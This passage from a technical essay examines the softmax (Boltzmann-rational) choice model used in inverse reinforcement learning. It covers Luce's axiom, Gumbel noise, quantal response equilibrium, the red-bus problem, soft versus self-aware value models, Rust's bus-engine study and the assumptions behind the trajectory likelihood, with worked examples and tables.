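Luce's rule has the same form as the Boltzmann-rational likelihood, but it does not specify how $v$ depends on value. Since $v(a)$ is positive, one can always write $v(a) = e^{u(a)}$, but this only defines $u$ as the logarithm of $v$. Obtaining the Boltzmann-rational likelihood requires the further assumption that $u(a) = \beta Q^*(s,a)$.

One argument for that claim starts from the constant bonus in an endless task, which raises all Q-values equally and should not change behaviour. Suppose that $v(a) = f(Q^*(s,a))$ for some increasing function $f$, and that adding any constant $k$ to all the Q-values in a state leaves the choice probabilities alone. Then for all values $x$ and $y$

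$$\frac{f(x+k)}{f(y+k)} = \frac{f(x)}{f(y)}$$

Raising a value by $k$ therefore multiplies $f$ by the same factor, whatever the starting value. The only increasing functions with this property are $f(x) = c\,e^{\beta x}$ with $c$ and $\beta$ positive, and $c$ cancels from the choice probabilities.

The power rule fails this test. Suppose a bonus adds 10 to both Q-values in cell 3. If probabilities are proportional to the Q-values, the probability of the better action falls from 55% to 52%, so the walker chooses more randomly because of a bonus she gets either way. The power rule does have one advantage over the softmax. Multiplying every reward by a constant leaves its probabilities unchanged, whereas the softmax needs a new $\beta$ to keep the same probabilities. A rule that makes choices depend only on differences between values cannot also make them depend only on ratios.

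People's choices may depend on more than differences in reward. A driver may try to save five minutes on a ten-minute trip but not on a five-hour drive. The softmax with a fixed $\beta$ makes her equally likely to save the five minutes on both trips.

### Values with Gumbel noise

Luce's axiom restricts choice probabilities without describing the process that produces them. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed such a process in 1927. In his theory, each option has a fixed value, a person perceives that value with a random error, and she picks the option with the highest perceived value. In the best-known version, the errors are independent and normally distributed.

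Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, traces how psychologists connected the two theories. In a table in Luce's book, the two theories gave almost identical predictions for choices between two options. Holman and Marley then found that they agree exactly for menus of any size if the disturbance follows the double exponential distribution, now usually called the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a draw below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Luce and Patrick Suppes reported the result in 1965.

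The derivation takes a few lines. Let the demonstrator perceive each action's value as $Q^*(s,a) + \varepsilon_a/\beta$, where the $\varepsilon_a$ are independent Gumbel draws, and let her take the action with the highest perceived value. She takes $a$ if every other action $b$ satisfies

$$\varepsilon_b < \varepsilon_a + \beta\,[Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b)]$$

Suppose that $\varepsilon_a = x$. The probability of this inequality for one particular $b$ is then

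$$\exp\!\big(-e^{-x}\, e^{-\beta[Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,b)]}\big)$$

Because the draws are independent, these probabilities multiply across the other actions. Weighting the product by the Gumbel density of $x$, which is $e^{-x}\exp(-e^{-x})$, and integrating over $x$ gives

$$P(a \mid s) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x} \exp(-c\,e^{-x})\,dx, \qquad c = \sum_{b \in A} e^{-\beta[Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,b)]}$$

The density contributes the $b = a$ term, which equals 1. Substituting $t = e^{-x}$ turns the integral into $\int_0^\infty e^{-ct}\,dt = 1/c$, and multiplying top and bottom by $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$ gives the softmax.

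In this derivation, the standard deviation of the perceived value is about $1.28/\beta$. A walker with $\beta = 1$ therefore typically misjudges the value of each step in the corridor by about 1.28, which is not much less than the gap of 1.54 in cell 3.

The Gumbel shape makes a large difference only when an error loses a lot of reward. With normal noise of the same spread, the walker steps right from cell 3 with probability 80% instead of 82%. But a wrong action that loses 8 has a probability of about 1 in 3,000 under Gumbel noise and about 1 in 190,000 under normal noise. One such error is therefore very different evidence under the two models, even though an experiment with close choices could hardly distinguish them.

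Yellott proved that if the disturbances are independent and have the same distribution for every option, only the Gumbel distribution reproduces Luce's rule for choices among three options as well as between two. For choices between two options alone, other distributions also reproduce the rule exactly.

He also derived the Gumbel distribution from a weaker condition than Luce's axiom. Suppose a person chooses one drink from coffee, tea and milk, first with one serving of each available and then with $k$ identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that the total probability of choosing coffee should be the same in both cases. Among theories of Thurstone's kind, only the one with Gumbel noise guarantees this for every $k$. The best of $k$ independent Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw raised by $\ln k$, so every drink gains the same amount and the choice probabilities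 don't change.

The economist Daniel McFadden turned this model into a standard forecasting tool in the 1970s. His version, the conditional logit, values each option as a weighted sum of measured attributes, such as the cost and duration of a trip by car or by bus. The analyst estimates the weights from the trips that people took. This is inverse reinforcement learning with a single decision and a reward that is linear in features. The single decision makes estimation much easier because the log-likelihood has no separate local peaks. With several steps, it can have them, because each Q-value contains a maximum over later actions. Ramachandran and Amir describe the posterior over rewards as typically having several peaks.

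### Misjudgements, slips and unseen reasons

The Gumbel derivation supports the softmax for a demonstrator who errs while comparing her options, but not for one who knows the best action and accidentally presses the wrong key one time in twenty. The softmax with $\beta = 1$ gives the wrong key a probability of 47.5% if it is worth 0.1 less than the right one, and about $4 \times 10^{-44}$ if it is worth 100 less, so a single slip with a large loss would almost rule out her true reward.

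Economists often take the random term to represent the reasons for a choice that the analyst did not measure, rather than error by the person choosing. For example, a commuter may take the slower bus because she likes to read on the way. That is the best choice for her, but it looks like noise to an analyst who has no data on reading.

The choice probabilities are the same whether the noise is misjudgement or an unseen reason, so we cannot tell which from choices alone. The difference matters when a machine acts on the inferred reward. If a driver took the slow road because she misjudged it, the machine should take the fast one, but if she was avoiding a school at closing time, the machine should take the slow road too, and the inferred reward lacks something important. Calling the parameter a "rationality coefficient" treats the noise as misjudgement.

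### Players who expect each other to err

In game theory, the usual solution of a game is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) replaces the best response with a noisy one. Players choose strategies with a higher expected payoff more often, and they assume that everyone else does the same.

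In the most common version, the noisy response is the softmax with expected payoffs in place of Q-values, so players make an error less often the more expected payoff it loses them. This part comes from Luce and the econometric choice models. In a game, though, each player's expected payoffs also depend on how often the other players err. A quantal response equilibrium is a set of choice probabilities for which the players' noisy responses give the same probabilities back. As the noise shrinks to zero, the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium, and in almost all games this limit selects a single one.

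An experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), shows what the noise explains. One player picks top or bottom while the other picks left or right. At top-left and bottom-right, the first player earns 80 cents and the second earns 40. At the other two outcomes, the first earns 40 cents and the second earns 80. In this symmetric game, 48% of first players chose top. Goeree and Holt then raised the first player's prize at top-left from 80 to 320 cents and changed nothing else.

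In the Nash equilibrium of the changed game, the first player still picks top half the time, because her probabilities have to keep the second player indifferent and his payoffs have not changed. The second player picks left 12.5% of the time. In the experiment, 96% of first players chose top and 16% of second players chose left.

With softmax responses, the second player sometimes picks left, so a larger prize makes top more attractive. At $\beta = 0.05$, with payoffs in cents, the equilibrium probabilities are about 82% for top and 22% for left. The model predicts the direction of the effect but underestimates its size. No single value of $\beta$ takes top above about 85%, because as players become more precise, the second player picks left less often, which reduces the advantage of top. Something else contributed to the observed 96%, perhaps the first player's belief that the second had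 not reasoned carefully.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that quantal response equilibrium can fit any distribution of behaviour in any game of this kind, even under strong restrictions on the noise, so a good fit is no evidence for the theory. The later *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games* argues that a few plausible conditions on the responses, such as choosing better options more often than worse ones, already restrict the data strongly. The softmax satisfies these conditions and is far more restrictive, because its only free parameter is $\beta$.

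Inverse reinforcement learning loses much of this advantage because the payoffs are also free parameters. For any demonstrator with a fixed policy that gives every action some probability, we can set $Q^*(s,a)$ to $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln P(a \mid s)$. The Bellman equation then gives a reward for each state and action under which she is exactly Boltzmann-rational. Suppose a walker always wants to go right but slips left on 5% of steps in every cell. At $\beta = 1$, the softmax fits her behavior perfectly with a reward that is $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$ lower for a step left than for a step right, but this is not her actual reward.

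Restricting the reward makes the softmax testable again. If the reward depends only on the cell, no reward produces that walker's behaviour, because equal gaps in cells 1 to 4 imply that cells 4 and 5 have the same value, which makes the gap in cell 5 zero. Such tests need a restricted reward, a known reward, or choices from more than one menu.

*Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) extends quantal response to games with several moves, and John Rust built similar noise into econometric models of repeated decisions. Both kinds of model have to specify whether people anticipate the noise in their own later choices.

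### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gérard Debreu criticized independence of irrelevant alternatives in a 1960 review of Luce's book. Later writers illustrate his objection with buses. A commuter drives half the time and takes a blue bus half the time. The bus company then adds an otherwise identical red bus. According to Blavatskyy (2023), the red bus should take half of the blue bus's share and none of the car's, leaving the car with 1/2 and each bus with 1/4.

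Luce's rule instead gives each option a probability of 1/3. The car and the blue bus have equal numbers because the commuter chose them equally often, and the red bus must have the same number as the blue one. Adding a bus that differs only in colour therefore makes the commuter drive less often. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) call this the main shortcoming of Luce's model and report that experiments have found systematic violations of it.

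The mistake comes from the Gumbel derivation's assumption that noise is independent across options. With two buses, the model draws a separate error for each, and the larger of the two is on average $\ln 2/\beta$ higher than a single draw. But a real commuter who overrates buses today overrates both colours. When every option on the menu has the same number of copies, as on Yellott's table of drinks, each kind of option gets the same increase, so the increases cancel and the mistake doesn't show up in the choice probabilities.

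The same problem arises in a decision process whenever the action list contains duplicates. Suppose the walker in the corridor is a video game character, and the observer's program lists one direction twice because two keys produce it. The table shows what the observer then infers from seeing the walker step right from cell 3, with $\beta = 1$.

| Actions listed in cell 3 | P(right) if cell 5 pays | P(right) if nothing pays | Odds factor for "cell 5 pays" |
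|---|---|---|---|
| left, right | 82% | 50% | 1.65 |
| left, right, right | 90% | 67% | 1.35 |
| left, left, right | 70% | 33% | 2.10 |

After the same ten steps right from cell 3, the odds factor is about 150 with the plain list, 21 with "right" listed twice and 1,700 with "left" listed twice.

When the observer knows the environment, exact duplicate actions are easy to find and merge because they have the same reward and transition probabilities. Near-duplicates are harder to handle. Suppose a driver on an empty road can brake or steer, and all her options are equally good. If the model divides steering into three angles, it gives braking a probability of 1/4. If it uses 31 angles, the probability is 1/32. Choosing the grid therefore introduces an unnoticed assumption about how often she brakes. Models that score whole trajectories have a related problem where paths branch.

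### Correlated noise as a repair

The nested logit groups similar options and applies the softmax twice, with a coefficient $\mu$ inside each group and $\beta$ between groups, where $\mu \geq \beta$. The value of a group $g$ is

$$W(g) = \frac{1}{\mu} \ln \sum_{b \in g} e^{\mu Q(b)}$$

and the probability of choosing from that group is proportional to $e^{\beta W(g)}$. With two equally good buses and a car of the same value, the buses together get $2^{\beta/\mu}/(1 + 2^{\beta/\mu})$. If $\mu = \beta$, this is 2/3, as in Luce's rule. If $\mu$ is twice $\beta$, it is 59%, and as $\mu$ grows it approaches the sensible 1/2. The model is equivalent to giving the options in a group correlated Gumbel noise.

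The multinomial probit goes further and allows any pattern of correlation in normally distributed noise. For larger menus its probabilities have no simple formula, so the analyst has to approximate them numerically. Doing this for every state and every candidate reward would add to an already slow computation. Real choices also depart from Luce's rule in ways other than correlation. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) cite evidence that a normalisation model, in which the value of each option is scaled by the values of the others, explains behaviour better than the probit does.

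All of these repairs need information that demonstrations seldom contain. The modeller has to decide which actions belong together, or estimate it from choices with different menus. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* points out that Luce's original test requires choices from every possible menu, which most experiments and surveys cannot collect, and offers a test that works with whatever menus the data include. A demonstrator in a fixed environment usually faces only one menu in each state, so her demonstrations can show that she steps right more often than left, but not what she would do if a third option were removed.

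### Inverse planning in psychology

Psychologists reached the same model by asking how people infer each other's goals. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe framed this inference as inverting a model of a roughly rational agent in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, before Ramachandran and Amir published their method. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested the idea most fully in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. They modelled choices as a softmax over the expected value of each action, with a coefficient $\beta$, and asked whether applying Bayes' rule to this model would reproduce people's guesses about where someone is heading.

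Sixteen participants watched a dot move through a maze of 17 by 9 squares with three marked goals, A, B and C. A cover story described the dot as an intelligent alien. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In the model, each move carries a penalty proportional to its length until the alien reaches its goal, so a direct route is best.

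When the alien went around a wall that had a gap, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even though the alien's last few moves were equally consistent with both. The gap offered a much shorter route to B, so the detour was a much larger error if the alien was heading for B than if it was heading for A.

Baker and colleagues compared four accounts of the alien's goal by how well each correlated with the average ratings, using cross-validation so that a more flexible account had no unfair advantage. In a second experiment, 16 participants saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point.

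| Assumption about the goal | Correlation, experiment 1 | Correlation, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Goal can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Fixed goal, possibly with a subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Only the latest move counts | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The 0.97 is less impressive given that an account using only the latest move reached 0.96. The accounts gave similar results on most animations, and the difference came mainly from cases like the detour around the gap. In a third experiment, where participants predicted later behaviour, the account with subgoals did best.

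In the first experiment, the best value of $\beta$ was 0.5 for the account with one fixed goal and 2.0 for the one with changing goals, although the paths were the same. The fixed-goal account can explain a turn in the alien's path only as noise, which lowers its $\beta$. A low estimate of $\beta$ can therefore be a sign that the list of candidate rewards is too short.

This study is often used to justify the softmax as a model of behaviour. Brown and Niekum, for example, cite it as evidence that the formula predicts human actions. But the experimenters drew the paths themselves, and the data are the judgements of people watching them. A close fit therefore suggests that people *interpret* others as noisy planners, not that people act that way. All four accounts also used the softmax, so the comparison does not test the exponential against another error model. Baker and colleagues themselves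 noted that human action may be irrational in many situations, that people may plan nearly optimally when finding their way across a flat space, and that our intuitive picture of other people may be simpler than the people themselves.

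## Which future the demonstrator is assumed to expect

When one choice leads to another, the value of the first depends on how the demonstrator will make the second. The Boltzmann-rational likelihood gives her a chance of erring at each later action, but it evaluates her current action with $Q^*$, which assumes that all her later actions will be optimal. It therefore models a demonstrator who regularly errs but never expects to err in the future.

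A weekend skier may choose the steep run because it would be the best way down if she skied it well, and then fall on it. Another skier of the same ability expects to make mistakes, so she takes the gentle run. An observer who models both with $Q^*$ will misread the second skier, because she does not expect to ski optimally.

### One tree, three values

Suppose a demonstrator with $\beta = 0.2$ chooses between two actions, with no discounting. "Safe" ends the task with a reward of 8. "Narrow" gives no immediate reward but leads to a second state with three actions, whose rewards are 10, 0 and 0. No rewards follow the second choice, so she takes the action with reward 10 with probability $e^2/(e^2+1+1) = 7.39/9.39 \approx 0.79$. The disagreement is about how much "narrow" is worth to her when she makes the first choice.

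Under $Q^*$, the demonstrator expects to take the 10, so "narrow" is worth 10, which is 2 more than "safe". The softmax then gives "narrow" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.2 \times 2}) \approx 0.60$.

If she foresees her own errors, "narrow" is worth $0.787 \times 10 = 7.87$, slightly less than "safe". She then chooses "narrow" with probability $1/(1+e^{0.2 \times 0.13}) \approx 0.49$.

The soft value replaces the maximum over the three actions with a smoothed one:

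$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,b)} = 5 \ln 9.39 \approx 11.20$$

This makes "narrow" worth more than the largest reward in the tree, and she picks it with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.2 \times 3.20}) \approx 0.65$.

### Foreseeing one's own errors

In a longer task, the self-aware demonstrator's values depend on her policy and her policy depends on her values. Both have to satisfy

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) \sum_b \pi(b \mid s')\, Q^\pi(s',b), \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^\pi(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q^\pi(s,b)}}$$

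The left equation gives the ordinary value of following policy $\pi$, and the right one requires $\pi$ to be the softmax of those values. A policy and its values form a fixed point if they satisfy both equations. If the task ends after a known number of steps, a single backward pass from the last choice finds the fixed point, as in the tree.

McKelvey and Palfrey called this idea agent quantal response equilibrium in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) explain in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that the word "agent" is used because the theory treats a player's later moves as the moves of separate agents, each with its own noise. A player choosing now responds to how later agents will behave, including those who make her own later moves.

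The main illustration is the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing sum or pass. The first player can take 40 cents and leave 10 for the other. Each pass doubles the amounts and swaps who gets the larger one, and after four passes the first player gets 640 cents and the second 160. If both players were perfectly rational, the first would take immediately. At the last stage, the second player prefers taking 320 cents to passing and getting 160, so the first player should take at the stage before, and so on back to the start. In an experiment by McKelvey and Palfrey, the share of players who took was only 7% at the first stage, 38% at the second, 64% at the third and 75% at the last.

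Since a quarter of the last players passed, passing at the third stage was worth $0.75 \times 80 + 0.25 \times 640 = 220$ cents on average, against 160 for taking. Selfish players who expect errors can therefore make moves that look cooperative. Researchers had earlier explained these passes by altruism, which amounts to giving the players a different reward function. The noisy equilibrium keeps the selfish reward and changes what the players expect. However, the version that Goeree and colleagues fitted, which uses powers of the payoffs in place of exponentials, gives take rates of 16%, 27%, 37% and 69%. These rise as the observed rates do, but the third is far too low.

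### Noise that counts as reward

The soft value comes from a model of a demonstrator who makes no errors. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) studies the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month Zurcher either kept the engine in each bus or replaced it. Rust used ten years of records to try to recover the costs Zurcher was trading off. A footnote describes this as solving the "inverse" of the usual maintenance problem.

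In Rust's simplest model, the optimal rule is to replace an engine once its mileage passes a fixed threshold. But Zurcher had replaced engines at mileages from 82,400 to 387,300, and no single threshold produces that spread. The usual remedy was to add a random error to the optimal decision. Rust called this "internally inconsistent", because it assumes that a person optimises and then that he departs from the optimum at random.

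He gave the random term a different meaning. Each month, each option comes with a shock to its utility that Zurcher sees and the statistician does not. A mechanic's remark about an odd noise would be one example. Zurcher adds the shocks to the ordinary rewards, takes the best total, and knows that he will see fresh shocks next month and choose well again. If the shocks are independent Gumbel draws with mean zero and a spread set by $1/\beta$, his choice probabilities are a softmax and the expected value of his best option in a state is the log-sum formula above. The Q-values then follow from a soft Bellman equation:

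$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

This explains why "narrow" can be worth 11.20. Its three actions yield 10, 0 and 0 before the shocks, and the demonstrator sees the shocks before taking the action with the highest total. More actions mean more chances of a large shock. A state with three actions that each yield 10 is worth $10 + 5\ln 3 \approx 15.5$, and a state with three actions that yield 0 is worth 5.5.

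In the soft-value model, having more options adds value even when the options are equally good. This is sensible if the demonstrator is choosing a street to eat in, because three restaurants that are equally good on average let her follow her mood that evening. It is absurd if her choices vary only because her finger slips. With $\beta = 0.2$, the model has her choose a room with three worthless buttons over a room with one worthless button 75% of the time.

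Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning derived the same equations from the maximum-entropy principle instead. Levine, Koltun and Popović use them as the likelihood in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, and describe the resulting choices as nearly deterministic when the stakes are high and random when all options are equal. According to Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this demonstrator maximises her total reward plus a bonus for randomising, measured by the entropy of her choices. In the tree, her expected reward after "narrow" is 7.87 and the bonus is 3.33, for a total of 11.20.

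Gleave and Toyer say that the bonus allows the method to model suboptimal actions as random mistakes. The equations fit that description poorly. Mistakes leave a person worse off, so someone who knows she makes them would avoid states where she makes many, but the entropy bonus makes a state more attractive the more randomly she will act there. Rust's interpretation fits his equations, but it requires the strong assumption that, given the mileage, this month's shock carries no information about next month's. A noise that a mechanic hears in both March and April would violate this assumption.

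### What avoiding "narrow" reveals

Suppose that the observer knows everything about the tree except the large prize in the second state, and sees the demonstrator choose "safe" in 60% of many runs. The log-odds of "narrow" are $\ln(0.4/0.6) \approx -0.41$. Dividing by $\beta$ shows that "narrow" is worth 5.97 to her, which is 2.03 less than "safe". This calculation is the same under all three models, but each requires a different prize to produce that value.

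| Model | Inferred prize | Predicted share who take the prize once inside |
|---|---|---|
| $Q^*$ | 5.97 | 62% |
| Self-aware | 8.26 | 72% |
| Soft values | 1.32 | 39% |

A machine with steady hands that acts for her should go through "narrow" only if the prize is above 8. An observer who uses the self-aware model will send the machine through "narrow", while an observer who uses either of the other models will not.

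Her choices in the second state can distinguish the three models, because all of them use the same softmax there. If she takes the prize 72% of the time, the prize is worth 8.26, and only the self-aware model also fits her first choice. Data on first choices alone cannot distinguish the models.

The test works because the observer has fixed the reward for entering. If the reward can depend on any state and action, each model fits both choices. For example, a self-aware demonstrator with the original prize of 10 enters 49% of the time. An observer using $Q^*$ can reproduce this by giving the step into "narrow" a reward of -2.13, as if she disliked the entrance. An observer using soft values needs a reward of -3.33.

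Now suppose a railing removes the two worthless actions. The demonstrator can no longer go wrong, so she enters 60% of the time. The observer who uses $Q^*$ still predicts 49%, because the best action is as good as before. The observer who uses soft values predicts a fall to 43%, because she has two fewer options. Both observers mistook an effect of her limited competence for a preference, and this mistake carries over to every new environment where the inferred reward is used.

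### Where the three models agree

If an action has no effect on later states, the future adds the same amount to every option and cancels from the softmax. Rust notes that McFadden's model of single decisions is this special case of his own. The last decision of any task is another. The models also converge in the tree as $\beta$ grows:

| $\beta$ | $Q^*$ | Self-aware | Soft values |
|---|---|---|---|
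| close to 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

At a very low $\beta$, a demonstrator with soft values picks each of the tree's four endings about equally often. Three of them lie behind "narrow", so she chooses "narrow" about three-quarters of the time.

The three models do not converge at high $\beta$ when several later actions tie for best. Suppose that "safe" pays 10 and "narrow" leads to two actions that also pay 10. The soft value of "narrow" is $10 + \ln 2/\beta$. Its advantage shrinks as $\beta$ grows, but the softmax multiplies it by $\beta$, so the demonstrator chooses "narrow" two-thirds of the time at every $\beta$. Under the other two models, she chooses it half the time. Ties like this are common in grid worlds, where many routes to a goal have the same length.

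In the corridor, the three models predict nearly the same behaviour even at $\beta = 1$, although they assign different values to the cells. Being in cell 5 is worth 10 to a walker who plans with $Q^*$, about 7.4 to one who foresees her errors, and about 13.0 under soft values. The probabilities of stepping right from cell 3 are 82%, 83% and 84%, respectively. Errors are about as likely, and lose about as much reward, whichever way the walker turns, so foreseeing them lowers both Q-values by similar amounts and leaves the gap between them almost unchanged. The choice of model matters when mistakes lose much more reward on some routes than on others.

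### More than one consistent future

The self-aware model has a difficulty that the others lack. Suppose that a job pays 0.2 a day for as long as a person stays, quitting pays nothing and is final, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\beta = 1$. Let $p$ be the probability that she stays on any given day. Then staying is worth

$$Q = 0.2 + 0.99\,p\,Q, \qquad p = \frac{e^{Q}}{e^{Q}+1}$$

Three different futures satisfy both equations.

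| She stays each day with probability | Value of staying |
|---|---|
| 63% | 0.53 |
| 93% | 2.65 |
| almost 100% | 20 |

If the demonstrator expects to keep the job, staying is worth 20 and she almost never quits by mistake. If she expects to quit by mistake within days, staying is worth little, and she does quit within days because the softmax makes mistakes common when they lose little value. Both expectations are self-fulfilling under the same reward and $\beta$, so the model assigns no definite probability to her actions until the observer decides which future she expects.

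Asadi and Littman (2017), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the problem is general. They found a small decision process in which repeatedly averaging action values with softmax weights can settle on either of two sets of values. This happens because raising an action's value also raises its weight in the average. Near the middle solution for the job, a small change in the value of staying grows by about 9% with each round of the calculation, so repeated calculation moves away from that solution towards one of the other two.

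Under the log-sum formula, by contrast, if every action value changes by at most $d$, the soft value also changes by at most $d$, and discounting reduces that to at most $\gamma d$. Repeating the calculation therefore converges to the same answer from any starting point. The ordinary maximum has the same property, so $Q^*$ is unique too. Rust proved uniqueness for his model. In the job example, the log-sum formula gives staying a value very close to 20.

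Asadi and Littman proposed a replacement that takes the logarithm of the average of the exponentials instead of their sum. It keeps the guarantee and removes the bonus for having more options, so three equally good actions are worth the same as one. But it undervalues a state with one good action among bad ones. The value of the second state of the tree falls from 11.20 to 5.70, well below the 7.87 that the demonstrator would earn there.

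A fixed end date also makes the solution unique, because the calculation runs backwards from the last day. If the job lasts a few hundred days, this calculation reaches the pessimistic solution, and she has a 37% chance of quitting on her first day. Raising $\beta$ to 1.5 leaves only the solution in which she stays. The ambiguity comes from combining noisy choice with a long future, a combination that is common in recorded human behaviour.

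### Working backwards from values to rewards

In each model, scoring one candidate reward requires solving for a whole table of values. Rust's method, the nested fixed point algorithm, has an inner loop that solves the soft Bellman equation for the current cost parameters and an outer loop that changes the parameters to raise the likelihood. On an IBM PC in 1987, with mileage divided into 90 intervals, the inner loop took 60 seconds, and evaluating the likelihood and its derivatives on 16,000 monthly observations took another 180. With 90 states, planning took the smaller share of the time, but that share grows quickly with the number of states.

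Soft values, $Q^*$ and the self-aware version all need about the same computation per iteration. The soft version is smooth, whereas the maximum in $Q^*$ has a kink wherever two actions tie. Rust used this smoothness to get exact derivatives as a by-product of solving for the soft values. In an infinite-horizon task, iteration on the self-aware version is not guaranteed to converge, and an observer must start from several points to check for other solutions.

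The Bellman equation turns a table of $Q^*$ back into a reward in one step, so an observer can start from Q-values instead of rewards. ValueWalk, the sampling method that Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2024, proposes a table of Q-values, computes the corresponding reward, looks up that reward's prior density and puts the Q-values straight into the softmax, whereas Ramachandran and Amir's sampler proposes a reward and then plans. Because the prior is a density over rewards and ValueWalk moves among Q-values, it has to correct for how the conversion changes volume. Bajgar and colleagues found that omitting this correction made little difference in practice.

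ValueWalk also needs gradients to propose distant Q-values that are still plausible. It therefore replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with an average of the next state's Q-values under softmax weights, whose sharpness the user sets. The self-aware model uses the same average. If the sharpness equals the demonstrator's $\beta$, the sampler stops approximating $Q^*$ and assumes a demonstrator who foresees her errors. In the tree, a proposed table in which "narrow" is worth 10 implies no reward for entering if the maximum is exact. With softmax weights at 0.2, the second state is worth only 7.87, so the sampler infers a reward of 2.13 for entering. A high sharpness avoids this, so the setting affects which rewards the method infers as well as its speed.

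The same reversal works for the other two models, with the log-sum or the policy's average in place of the maximum. In the self-aware model, an observer who starts from Q-values also never has to search for fixed points, because the three values of staying in the job all convert back to the same reward of 0.2. The observer still has to assign a probability to each of the three values, because a prior on rewards does not determine how to divide its weight among futures that share one reward.

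The Q-based variational method of Bajgar and colleagues does not use sampling. It represents the observer's beliefs about the Q-values as a joint Gaussian distribution fitted to the demonstrations. The maximum of several uncertain Gaussian values is not Gaussian, so the method approximates it by combining the actions two at a time and treating each intermediate result as Gaussian. Bajgar and colleagues also tried using the action with the highest mean, which worked well in most cases. The two approximations differ because an observer who is unsure which of two actions is better should expect the better one to be worth more than either action's mean. With two independent values of mean 10 and standard deviation 1, the larger averages 10.56. This increase comes from the observer's uncertainty about the reward and shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, unlike the similar increase in the soft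 value, which is part of the model of the demonstrator.

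## Multiplying over state-action pairs: the independence assumption

Ramachandran and Amir assumed a stationary policy, one that does not change with time or in response to earlier actions and observations. From this they concluded that the state-action pairs are independent given the reward, which they used to justify multiplying the probabilities of the recorded actions.

Given the current state and the demonstrator's policy, her next action is independent of the earlier states and actions. The formula requires only this conditional independence. The pairs themselves are not independent, since if a walker in the corridor steps right from cell 4, the next pair has to start in cell 5.

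### Where the product comes from

The trajectory probability in the first section left out the demonstrator's history. If $h_t$ stands for everything that happened before time $t$, the full version is

$$P(D \mid R, \beta) = \rho_0(s_1) \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, h_t, R, \beta)\; T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The history is absent from the transition term because the environment is Markov. Removing it from the action term takes an assumption about the person:

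$$P(a_t \mid s_t, h_t, R, \beta) = P(a_t \mid s_t, R, \beta)$$

Stationarity alone does not guarantee that actions are independent given the reward and $\beta$. Suppose a commuter always passes a pillar on the left, although both sides are equally short. Her policy is stationary, but we cannot infer which side she takes from her reward. After a week of watching we expect her to go left tomorrow, so her past actions help predict the next one. Her actions are independent given her policy, but they are independent given her reward and $\beta$ only if those two determine the policy completely, as they do in the softmax.

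The policy need not be stationary either. A traveller with a train to catch may act differently ten minutes before departure than one minute before. The product still holds if the observer computes a separate set of Q-values for each moment.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, wrote the likelihood in a form that keeps the policy and the reward apart. Their model draws a reward, then draws a policy given that reward, and then lets the policy produce the actions:

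$$P(D \mid R) \;\propto\; \int \Big[\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]\, p(\pi \mid R)\, d\pi$$

The product is inside the integral, so the observer multiplies the probabilities of the state-action pairs under each policy, then averages over policies. The standard likelihood is the special case in which $p(\pi \mid R)$ puts all its weight on one softmax policy. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis called the 2007 formula an "ad hoc choice" and probably the weakest point of the method.

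### When the environment's terms do not cancel

The starting-state and transition terms normally cancel from the posterior, but the observer has to keep track of them in at least three situations.

If the demonstrator chooses where to start, $\rho_0$ depends on $R$, so the starting state is evidence about $R$. For example, a walker who can enter the corridor at any cell and enters at cell 4 probably wants to be near that end.

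If the observer does not know the transition probabilities and estimates them from the same demonstrations, the transition term cancels only when the observer compares rewards under the same $T$. The recorded transitions then affect the inferred reward indirectly, because they help determine $T$, and the Q-values depend on $T$.

In the third situation, the recorder decides whether to keep a walk based on its outcome. Suppose he films three steps starting from cell 2 and saves only the films that end in cell 5. Every saved film shows three steps right, whatever the walker wants, so it carries no evidence about her reward. The product of the action probabilities at $\beta = 1$ would still favour a reward in cell 5 over no reward by about 4.5 to 1.

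Rust's model needs a matching assumption about its shocks. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields, write it as

$$p(s', \varepsilon' \mid s, \varepsilon, a) = g(\varepsilon' \mid s')\, p(s' \mid s, a)$$

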